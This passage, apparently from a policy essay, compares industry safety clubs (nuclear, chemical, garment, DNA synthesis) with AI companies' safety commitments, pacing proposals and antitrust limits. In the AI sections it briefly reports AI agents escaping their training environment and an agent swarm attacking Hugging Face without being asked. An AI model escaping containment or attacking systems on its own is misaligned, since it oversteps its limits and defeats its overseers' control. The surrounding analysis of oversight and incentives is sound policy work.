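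Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and the industry's record improved. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, partly because they broke down less often. But the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained 20 years of experience. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with to see how much would have happened without it.

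In the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, and some utilities sold their reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. This partly tests whether INPO's success depended on a lack of competition. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not get worse at these plants, and by some measures improved. But a competing generator earns nothing while its reactor is shut down, so these companies had their own reason to prevent faults. A harder test would involve companies that could gain by skipping a precaution.

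Inspections also missed serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor vessel's lid, even though INPO and the regulator had both been inspecting the plant for years.

### Clothing brands and the factories of Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom worked in its garment factories. Within weeks European brands such as H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international trade union federations. More than 200 companies eventually signed, covering about 1,600 factories.

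The brands promised to pay for independent inspections, require their suppliers to make repairs, and help make the repairs affordable. The Accord hired its own engineers and published their reports, so anyone could look up a factory's faults and see whether the owner had fixed them.

Under the Accord, a factory that refused to make repairs received warnings, and then every signatory had to stop buying from it. This was a much stronger penalty than one brand could impose, because a factory that loses one customer can look for another. The Accord cut off more than 100 factories this way. The rule also removed the temptation for a brand to keep buying from a dangerous supplier at lower prices while others paid for repairs.

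The unions, which sat on the Accord's governing body, could take a brand that broke its promises to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands, accusing each of failing to make its suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

Brands had little reason to sue one another for being slow, and each might worry about being sued in return. The unions' role eased this problem of second-order free riding, because they represented the people the precautions were meant to protect and a brand could not retaliate by withdrawing business from them.

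Walmart, Gap and other North American companies stayed out, and several objected to the legal liability. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had fewer than 30 members and inspected several hundred factories. It also published results and cut off factories that did not make repairs, but it did not give unions a comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. It closed at the end of 2018.

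Most of the evidence on repairs comes from the two organizations. By 2018 the Accord reported that its factories had corrected more than 80% of the faults found in the first inspections, and the Alliance reported more than 90%. If arbitration were essential for getting factories repaired, we would expect the Alliance to have done much worse. The similar figures suggest that factory owners made repairs because of the threat of losing many customers at once, at least while the brands were paying attention. Arbitration may have mattered more for keeping the brands' attention, or for making the Alliance's members work harder to avoid looking worse than the Accord's.

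The percentages can also mislead. Suppose nine factories have each made 90% of their repairs and a tenth has made 10%, for an average of 82%. If the programme cuts off the tenth factory and stops counting it, the average rises to 90% although no building has become safer. The workers at the tenth factory may be worse off if it finds a less demanding customer, or if it closes and they lose their jobs.

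One part of the Alliance's work has stronger evidence behind it. The economist Laura Boudreau randomly divided 84 factories into a group where the Alliance enforced a Bangladeshi law requiring safety committees of workers and managers, and a group where it enforced the law later. Enforcement made factories more likely to follow the law and modestly improved some measures of safety, without detectable harm to the business. The experiment tested one additional rule in factories that already belonged to the Alliance.

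The agreement's terms limited what it could prevent. The Accord's inspections covered fire, electrical and structural dangers, but not boilers. In 2017 a boiler exploded at a factory in the Accord's programme and killed at least ten people.

Factory owners resented being cut off, and one took the Accord to court. In 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the Accord to close its Bangladesh office. The order did not take effect at once, but in 2020 the Accord handed its inspections to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions. Firms that a club excludes may be able to persuade their own government to intervene, which is easier when the inspectors are foreign.

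### Companies that make DNA to order

Laboratories can order custom DNA by sending a sequence to a company that builds it. In 2002, scientists showed they could make poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups took the first steps to prevent misuse, including software that companies could use to check orders.

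In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). According to their announcement, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, they had about 80% of world gene synthesis capacity. Members agreed to compare orders with databases of dangerous organisms, check who their customers were, keep records, and refuse and report suspicious orders.

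According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a firm must demonstrate its ability to screen before it can join the industry consortium, but the consortium doesn't require any later test. A member that let its screening lapse would break its commitment, but the other members might never find out.

Screening costs money, delays orders, and sometimes means turning a customer away. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who heads a company in the industry, calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system" and warns that providers who skip screening may win the order. In *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, Beal and Alexanian (2025) also describe firms that don't screen undercutting the others on price and speed.

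These accounts explain how outsiders could profit, but they do not show how much business members have lost. Members also have an interest in a law that would impose the costs of screening on their rivals. The consortium's continued dominance suggests that screening has not driven members out of business. A later press release, carried by SynBioBeta, still put their share at about 80% of world capacity.

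A share of 80% is less reassuring here than it would be for pollution. If plants making 80% of chemical output cut their emissions, the public would get most of the possible benefit. But a person trying to obtain a dangerous sequence needs only one company willing to sell it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues this and estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China. That figure counts companies and doesn't measure how much DNA they make, but the number of possible sellers matters more for this danger than their size.

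Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the club works, because companies seldom publicize the orders they refuse, and anyone who got past the screening would have good reason to keep quiet.

### The government turns screening into a condition of sale

The consortium's members had few benefits they could deny to firms outside it. A reputation as a responsible supplier had some value, but many customers could buy elsewhere. The US government then began to use its own purchasing to influence suppliers.

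In April 2024 the White House published a framework that required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that a May 2025 executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

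Two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, explain the new rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Federally funded researchers must buy DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must use screening systems verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that will test both the systems and the suppliers. The rules also cover machines that print DNA in a customer's own laboratory. They take full effect in October 2027.

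Buyers who commit a violation can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. A single researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, much as an accident at one chemical plant hurts every chemical company. Unlike a trade association, though, a university can discipline the person responsible.

The policy doesn't cover suppliers that sell only to private customers, and NTI's analysts say that nothing requires a certified supplier to screen private orders. Suppose a supplier earns 10 on each unscreened order and 8 on each screened one, and federally funded buyers place 30% of its orders. If it screens nothing, it loses those buyers, and its average across the original orders falls to 7. If it screens everything, it averages 8, so the policy gives it a good reason to start screening. But if it screens only the federally funded orders,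 it averages 9.4.

Congress or the agencies could close this gap by making certification depend on screening every customer. Then the supplier would choose between 7 and 8, and it would screen everyone as long as federally funded buyers placed more than 20% of its orders. A supplier with no federally funded customers would still have no reason to comply.

Some companies may screen everyone anyway, because running two systems costs money and invites mistakes. The biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do this, according to 王方 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, which relays a report from *Science*. In the same article, Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening, but warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without guaranteed funds. If NIST can't test suppliers, the government will have spent much more to end up with the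 same weakness as the consortium.

Many in the industry have asked for a law that covers everyone. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), signed in June by researchers, technologists and former officials, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January, that would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. Neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had become law by mid-November.

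A law would stop American non-members from undercutting members at home. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to influence foreign companies too, because suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. She also lists regulatory capture among the risks, since established companies could press for requirements that suit their existing screening systems.

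### How the four clubs compare

The table describes Responsible Care as King and Lenox studied it, and the DNA consortium before the government's policy of November 2026.

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Bangladesh Accord | DNA consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 firms | Every US reactor operator | Over 200 brands | Five at first, more later |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Strong after Rana Plaza | Strong in theory, as no disaster has tested it |
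| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Staff and peers, about every two years | Independent engineers, with public reports | A test on joining and none afterwards |
| Benefit that members could withhold | Association membership | Insurance on good terms | Orders from every signatory | Little beyond the name |
| Outside enforcer | None | Federal regulator | Arbitrators and courts | None |
| Evidence of results | Slower pollution cuts than non-members, but probably fewer accidents | Large improvement, with no non-members to compare | Most faults repaired, by its own count | Mostly members' accounts |

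All four industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone can't explain why their clubs turned out differently. A shared reputation gave firms a reason to set up a club and to sign, but chemical companies had as much reason as the others and still expelled nobody.

The number of members seems to matter less than theory suggests. In the model of price cartels, each extra firm makes an agreement harder to sustain. The Accord had more members than Responsible Care and much stronger enforcement, probably because its members did not have to punish one another. They paid a fee, engineers decided which factories had failed, and the unions could pursue a brand. When enforcement is separate from the members, an extra member mainly helps cover the costs.

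It is harder to tell whether inspection or outside enforcement did more, because INPO and the Accord had both and the other two clubs had little of either. Peach Bottom is a clue, since INPO had inspected the plant for years before the regulator closed it. In that case, inspection without a heavy penalty did not work. The regulator learned about the sleeping operators without INPO's help, though a regulator without inspectors inside the plant might have missed the problem.

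The enforcers in the successful clubs could also impose penalties that the members would not have imposed themselves. A federal regulator can close a reactor without losing sales, and a union can sue a brand without risking a similar suit against itself. King and Lenox proposed that clubs need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to recognize a breach and are independent enough not to use penalties to hurt business rivals. The chemical companies' critics were independent, but they could learn about emissions only because a law required companies to publish them.

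### Who joins and what comparisons can show

Comparisons between members and non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. A useless club will appear to make its members safer if the firms that join were already careful, while a useful one can appear to do harm when careless firms join to hide their records.

The second problem was more likely in the chemical industry, since dirtier firms were more likely to be members. But King and Lenox also found that dirty firms tended to clean up faster than clean ones. Members should therefore have improved quickly, so their slower improvement is stronger evidence against the program.

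The DNA consortium may have the first problem. Its founders were large companies with reputations to protect, and some might have screened without any agreement. A fair estimate of the club's effect would then exclude much of their screening. The club could still have helped by giving them a common standard and making it awkward for any of them to stop.

The factories in Bangladesh did not choose to join in the same sense, because their customers signed for them. But they sold to well-known foreign brands and had already met some of those brands' requirements. Workshops that made clothes for the local market, or took on subcontracted work without the brands' knowledge, remained outside both programmes. The repair figures are therefore weak evidence of what the same inspections would have achieved across the whole industry.

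The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoided selection by including every US nuclear operator, but its effect is hard to measure because researchers have no non-members to compare its members with. The same problem affects evidence on safety clubs in general, since the clubs best placed to prevent undercutting are those without outsiders.

The American DNA policy could provide a better comparison. It gives suppliers that sell to federally funded laboratories a new reason to screen by October 2027, but doesn't affect those with only private customers. NIST or independent researchers could test both groups before and after that date to see whether the threat of losing a large customer changed what suppliers did. However, the policy gives suppliers with only private customers no reason to agree to testing.

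## How AI companies have treated safety promises and rivals

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made the same voluntary safety commitments to the White House, such as letting outsiders test their models and protecting the models from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored the companies on 30 indicators copied word for word from the commitments. A company earned a point for each indicator if researchers found public documents showing that it had done what the indicator described.

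Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body run by the largest developers, scored 74.4% on average, while the others scored 40.7%. As with safety clubs in other industries, the gap doesn't show that membership raised scores. The Forum's members are mostly very large companies with staff to write safety documents, and several of the other companies hardly build advanced models. The scores also depend on what companies publish, so a company that protected its models well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. That may partly explain why companies scored lowest, 17% on average, on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

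At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies each made further promises to publish a framework defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had published no framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories the paper names (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI).

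Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The median score was about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would have scored 54%. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them, which would make it hard for rivals to identify violations and punish them.

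Neither set of promises included a penalty, and there is no public record of one signatory punishing another for falling short. The nearest thing to punishment was in July 2025, when researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized Elon Musk's company xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a safety report. xAI published one the next month, though the criticism may not have been the reason.

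At least one AI company has cut off a rival to protect its business. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its Claude models, saying that OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing.

### Clauses about what rivals do

Two companies have written down how a rival's conduct would affect their own precautions. One of them, OpenAI, wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements because of a careless competitor, on four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

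The last condition would still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a lot. If they rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar system with safeguards rated 2, OpenAI could drop to 3. A third company with the same clause could do the same. The most careless developer could pull the others down to just above its own level without any of them breaking a promise.

The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but each company can easily satisfy it on its own. If ten companies each add half a percentage point to the chance of a disaster, each can call its share small, though together they add five points.

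The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework was not much of a commitment in the first place, because it said too little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began revising the framework again in August 2026, after one of its models came close to a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

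Anthropic's early policies were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone. An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations.

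| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their level of safety, and to delay until it can |
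| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the main concern in the theory of technology races. In that situation, Anthropic may argue that its own models add little to a danger other companies have already created. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect its mission, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer decide.

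Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

### The case for and against matching clauses

Both clauses are matching strategies. OpenAI's lets it follow a rival down, while Anthropic's commits it to keeping up with rivals that are careful.

Anthropic mainly argues that a company which stops alone may make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. In game theory, a promise gives a rival a reason to slow down only if it is conditional, so that the rival loses something by not slowing down.

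How much Anthropic has to lose depends on the companies' incentives. If each would slow down once it was sure the others would too, Anthropic's clause is useful because rivals can expect restraint in return for their own. If each would rather race while the others hold back, the clause deters nobody.

The strongest argument against Anthropic's clause is that the company's duties depend on what it can find out about its rivals. It has to match their safety only when it has strong evidence that all of them are safe, so one secretive competitor is enough to release it from that duty. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgment. It also decides for itself whether it is ahead, and a company under commercial pressure may be quick to decide that it has lost its lead.

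A change like this also makes later promises harder to believe. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether the earlier policy had promised a pause regardless of what others did. One thought it would be odd to read "if needed, we will delay" as having an unstated exception for when rivals don't delay. Rivals can't easily tell when a company has broken a promise if careful readers can't agree on what it promised.

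### From a conditional offer to the White House Accord

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." As in the example of ten firms that must all sign, a single firm that prefers to race can prevent the agreement. But Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer, and its rivals learned what would persuade it to slow down.

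The employees' statement, which asked for the means to slow AI down, followed in July. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Days earlier, nearly every major technology company had signed an open letter urging the government to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed after a short delay, and Anthropic did not. Open models are the hardest kind to slow down because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run or alter them.

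The statement did not specify what pacing would involve. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interpreted it as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build systems above a given capability level. By that definition, a company that delays one model while others build equivalent ones has not paced the frontier.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the June offer. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarizes why he changed his mind. He had thought the 2023 campaign for a pause was premature because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he saw AI helping to build its successors across the industry, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to.

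He proposed that companies host embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while still limiting exports to it. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported access for independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Musk posted that Amodei was right. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security.

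OpenAI also took a harder step that month than agreeing with an essay. It paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI acted alone and in response to an incident, so the pause is evidence of its own caution rather than of cooperation among rivals.

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei wrote that the accord also advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because its terms concern how companies oversee themselves, a company could develop AI as fast as it liked without breaking them.

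### Two proposals on one day

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's proposals. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding ability. The releases broke no agreement, since the companies had not set a common limit. But a company deciding whether to hold back would have noticed that a major rival was not holding back.

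Amodei's second essay came out on 30 November. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better security and alignment (making models behave as people intend) than it had. It therefore delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company said that no incident had prompted the decision and that it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

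According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay.

Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described the wait as an experimental first step towards preventing a model from building better versions of itself without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading developer.

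Hours later OpenAI published its own plan, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the plan did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

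| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Congress | AI companies by agreement |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | OpenAI did not say |
| What happens to a violator | A regulator could block the training or release of its model | OpenAI did not say |
| Firms covered | All leading American developers | Those that agree |

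The table relies partly on Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which compared the plans and found that they differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI's plan is an industry safety agreement, whereas Amodei's would replace such an agreement with law, which he wrote was the only way to ensure that everyone complied.

### What rivals can see

Any agreement on pacing would first need a way for companies to see what their competitors are doing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained in a statement that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards.

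Anthropic's delay illustrates the difficulty. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But Anthropic had also mentioned the delay on 26 October in its share-sale prospectus, among the risks to investors. A false statement there carries legal liability, so Tech Trenches accepted that the company had probably moved something. Securities law made the claim more believable than a blog post would have, even though lawmakers designed it to protect shareholders.

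The 14-day wait is even harder to check because it bans capability research but allows safety research, and the same experiment can be both. A researcher studying why a new model misleads people may learn how to make it more reliable, and therefore more useful. Rivals would need someone inside the company to judge such cases, using a definition of capability research that all the companies accepted.

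Embedded evaluators could do this work, but the companies have limited their access, which thezvi attributes to concern about trade secrets. The same concern would limit what evaluators could tell competitors. An evaluator could tell rivals only whether a company kept a specific promise, but the rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment and any choices the company made about what the evaluator saw.

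Other outside checks cover less. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends hiring outsiders to review whether a company has followed its own framework. Anthropic has promised such a review about once a year, but it will cover only the company's procedures, not the results. thezvi said that companies could game written risk assessments, and that Anthropic had produced one document to satisfy a California law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

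Outsiders have nonetheless learned things that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examine its internal data and interview its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. An estimate like that could help a competitor judge whether Anthropic was really slowing down.

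OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common yardstick, and OpenAI promised to publish its scores although competitors could learn from them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable. OpenAI also calculates its scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

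### How long a breach would pay

Rivals can see a product when it goes on sale, but its developer may have been training and using it internally for months. In the example of firms A and B, a firm earns 10 a month when both comply, 15 while cheating undetected and 4 once punished. If a breach stayed hidden for six months, the cheat would still lose overall unless it faced an interest rate above 14% a month, so a delay of that length would not by itself make cheating attractive.

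If breaking the agreement earned 100 a month, a company with a 10% annual cost of capital would break it once it could hide the breach for more than about eight months.

The pace of research affects these figures. If research at Anthropic really goes twice as fast as it did a year ago, the company now loses about as much progress in a six-week delay as it did in a twelve-week delay then. A firm that cheats for six weeks would also gain twice as much. Inspections that were frequent enough in 2025 might therefore be too infrequent now.

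The proposed 90-day legal wait would slow companies down much more than Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. If a company trained four frontier models a year, a 14-day wait would mean its researchers had to use the previous model for 56 days of the year. A 90-day wait would raise that to 360 days, so the newest model would hardly ever help to build the next one. A company that secretly ignored the 90-day rule would gain almost a full generation of help from its newest models. A longer wait would therefore increase the temptation to cheat and require more inspection.

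### What it would cost to punish a rival

If the companies agreed on a limit and Google exceeded it, Anthropic and OpenAI could respond by racing again, but that would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

The other punishments look weak against a company of Google's size. Google has its own models, so losing access to Claude or ChatGPT would do it little harm. It could use profits from its other businesses to outlast a price war, much as rich newcomers could outlast the shipping conferences. Google has also invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so Anthropic would be punishing a company it depends on. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to cut off Google, they would risk breaking competition law.

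A smaller developer that buys its computing power from others would be easier to punish, but such developers also threaten the companies least. Cartels have historically had the same problem.

Holding back also puts a company at a disadvantage, which affects how much it resents a rival that doesn't. OpenAI said its September pause had seriously harmed its competitive position but did not give a figure. Its new monitoring, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, adds about 20% to the computing power it uses. A rival that dropped equivalent monitoring could do the same work with a sixth less computing power, and customers might never notice.

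Anthropic's investors did not punish it for delaying. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches warned that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay.

### Outsiders in China and among open-weight developers

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company delayed for six weeks and Chinese developers didn't slow down, that lead would shrink by between an eighth and a quarter. The lead would survive several such delays, so Chinese competition doesn't rule out a short pause, though it makes a longer one riskier.

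thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly because a country that has been catching up may not be able to push the frontier forward as quickly. He also notes that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills on chips and other technology that China could use for AI.

Limits on chip exports restrain companies outside an agreement without requiring American companies to lower their precautions, and chip sellers bear most of the cost. But the limits deter carelessness only if careful companies can escape them. If Chinese developers face the same restrictions however safe they are, the restrictions give them no added reason to be safe. Lifting some restrictions in return for inspections would give them a reason, though the United States might then be helping a competitor that it also considers a military rival.

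The three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul are hard to classify as either defectors or outsiders. They are formally defectors because they failed to publish what they had promised, but five companies from elsewhere did the same. Like outsiders, the Chinese companies had little to lose, because the other signatories had nothing to withhold from them.

Open-weight developers can't take back weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a product that customers reach over the internet. Punishing the developer afterwards may deter the next release, but it can't undo the first. The other members of an agreement would have to act while the model was still inside the company, when they could see it least clearly. Some open-weight developers also earn their money by selling other things, such as chips or cloud services, so it would not hurt them much if customers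 avoided the model.

### Self-interest and the companies' replies

Critics say that Anthropic's restraint also benefits the company. Tech Trenches said that Anthropic disclosed the delay to investors as a risk before the share sale and presented it to the public as safety leadership afterwards. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models ten days before the shares began trading. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei had said that an earlier decision to hold back the Mythos model from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead. The company drew far less attention to that longer delay at the time.

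A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) replied that the delay was only one of several costly steps, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. It is hard to see how a company would gain commercially from moving more than a hundred people this way, unless it expected the safety work to improve its products. Anthropic also says it has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and customers will be able to check whether it does so.

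Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected to the proposed law. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could stop it, and that established companies would end up writing the rules. This is a good argument against giving a regulator broad discretion, but a weaker one against a fixed waiting period for only the most advanced models, because a newcomer without such a model would not have to wait.

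METR's finding looks damaging for a company that asks the industry to slow down. Amodei does not deny it, since AI's growing help with AI research is one of his reasons for wanting a speed limit. He also wrote that stopping development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable. But a company can believe that and still benefit from racing until there is a law. METR studied a period before the delay, so its findings can't show whether Anthropic has slowed down since.

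### Rewards instead of punishment

Amodei relies on recruits and customers to reward good practice, and calls the result a "race to the top". Companies don't have to pay for these rewards. In Han and colleagues' models, firms did have to pay for the rewards they gave, and few kept giving them.

He acknowledges that the method works best for the leading company, but that a leader also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He adds that a company could set an example from second place.

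The best example of the method working is the embedded evaluator, where OpenAI followed Anthropic without either threatening the other. But only a few companies were involved, they faced heavy public pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later gave evaluators less than they had promised. Companies may copy a rival's announcement faster than they put the practice into effect.

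In Stelling and colleagues' study, a company that adopted every best practice in the companies' frameworks could have scored 54%. The median score was a third of that, which suggests that companies do not readily copy one another. The frameworks were less than two years old, though, so copying may take longer. Copying alone would also have left about half of the criteria unmet, because no company had yet adopted the remaining practices.

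Rewards also depend on what recruits and customers can see. They can ask whether a company admits evaluators, but hardly any of them could judge how well it guards its model weights, which is where the sixteen White House signatories scored worst. In the example of A and B, the loss of recruits and customers would have to outweigh the 5 that a firm gains by breaking the agreement. That loss might be enough to make a firm take a visible and fairly cheap precaution, but it is unlikely to make one accept a delay of several months in a race where a competitor might take the whole market.

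## Which punishments competition law allows

Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), whether a punishment is legal depends heavily on whether firms act alone or together. Anthropic would probably be within its rights if it alone stopped selling to a rival that had broken a safety agreement, but the rival could sue if Anthropic and OpenAI decided together to stop. When firms act together, it also matters what they agreed to do and how badly the target needs what they withhold.

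### The rule against restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so American courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They treat some kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against any benefit to it.

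A pacing agreement might fall into the first group. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see it as an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit how much they make or how fast they improve their products. The firm thinks a court would take a different view of companies that jointly paid for safety research while each set its own timetable.

Losing a private antitrust suit is expensive because the plaintiff can collect three times its loss. If 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that an agreement made the product worth 10% less for a year, their loss is $240 million and the damages are $720 million. Each member of the agreement is liable for the whole sum.

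The companies would answer that they had held back for the public's safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them, so clients could not compare bids. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. Without deciding whether that was true, the Court held that the Sherman Act assumes competition serves the public, so judges may ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition.

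The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) that a court might be more lenient about AI than in this ruling, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But people who drive over a bridge are also outsiders to the engineer's contract, so only the scale of the harm is new.

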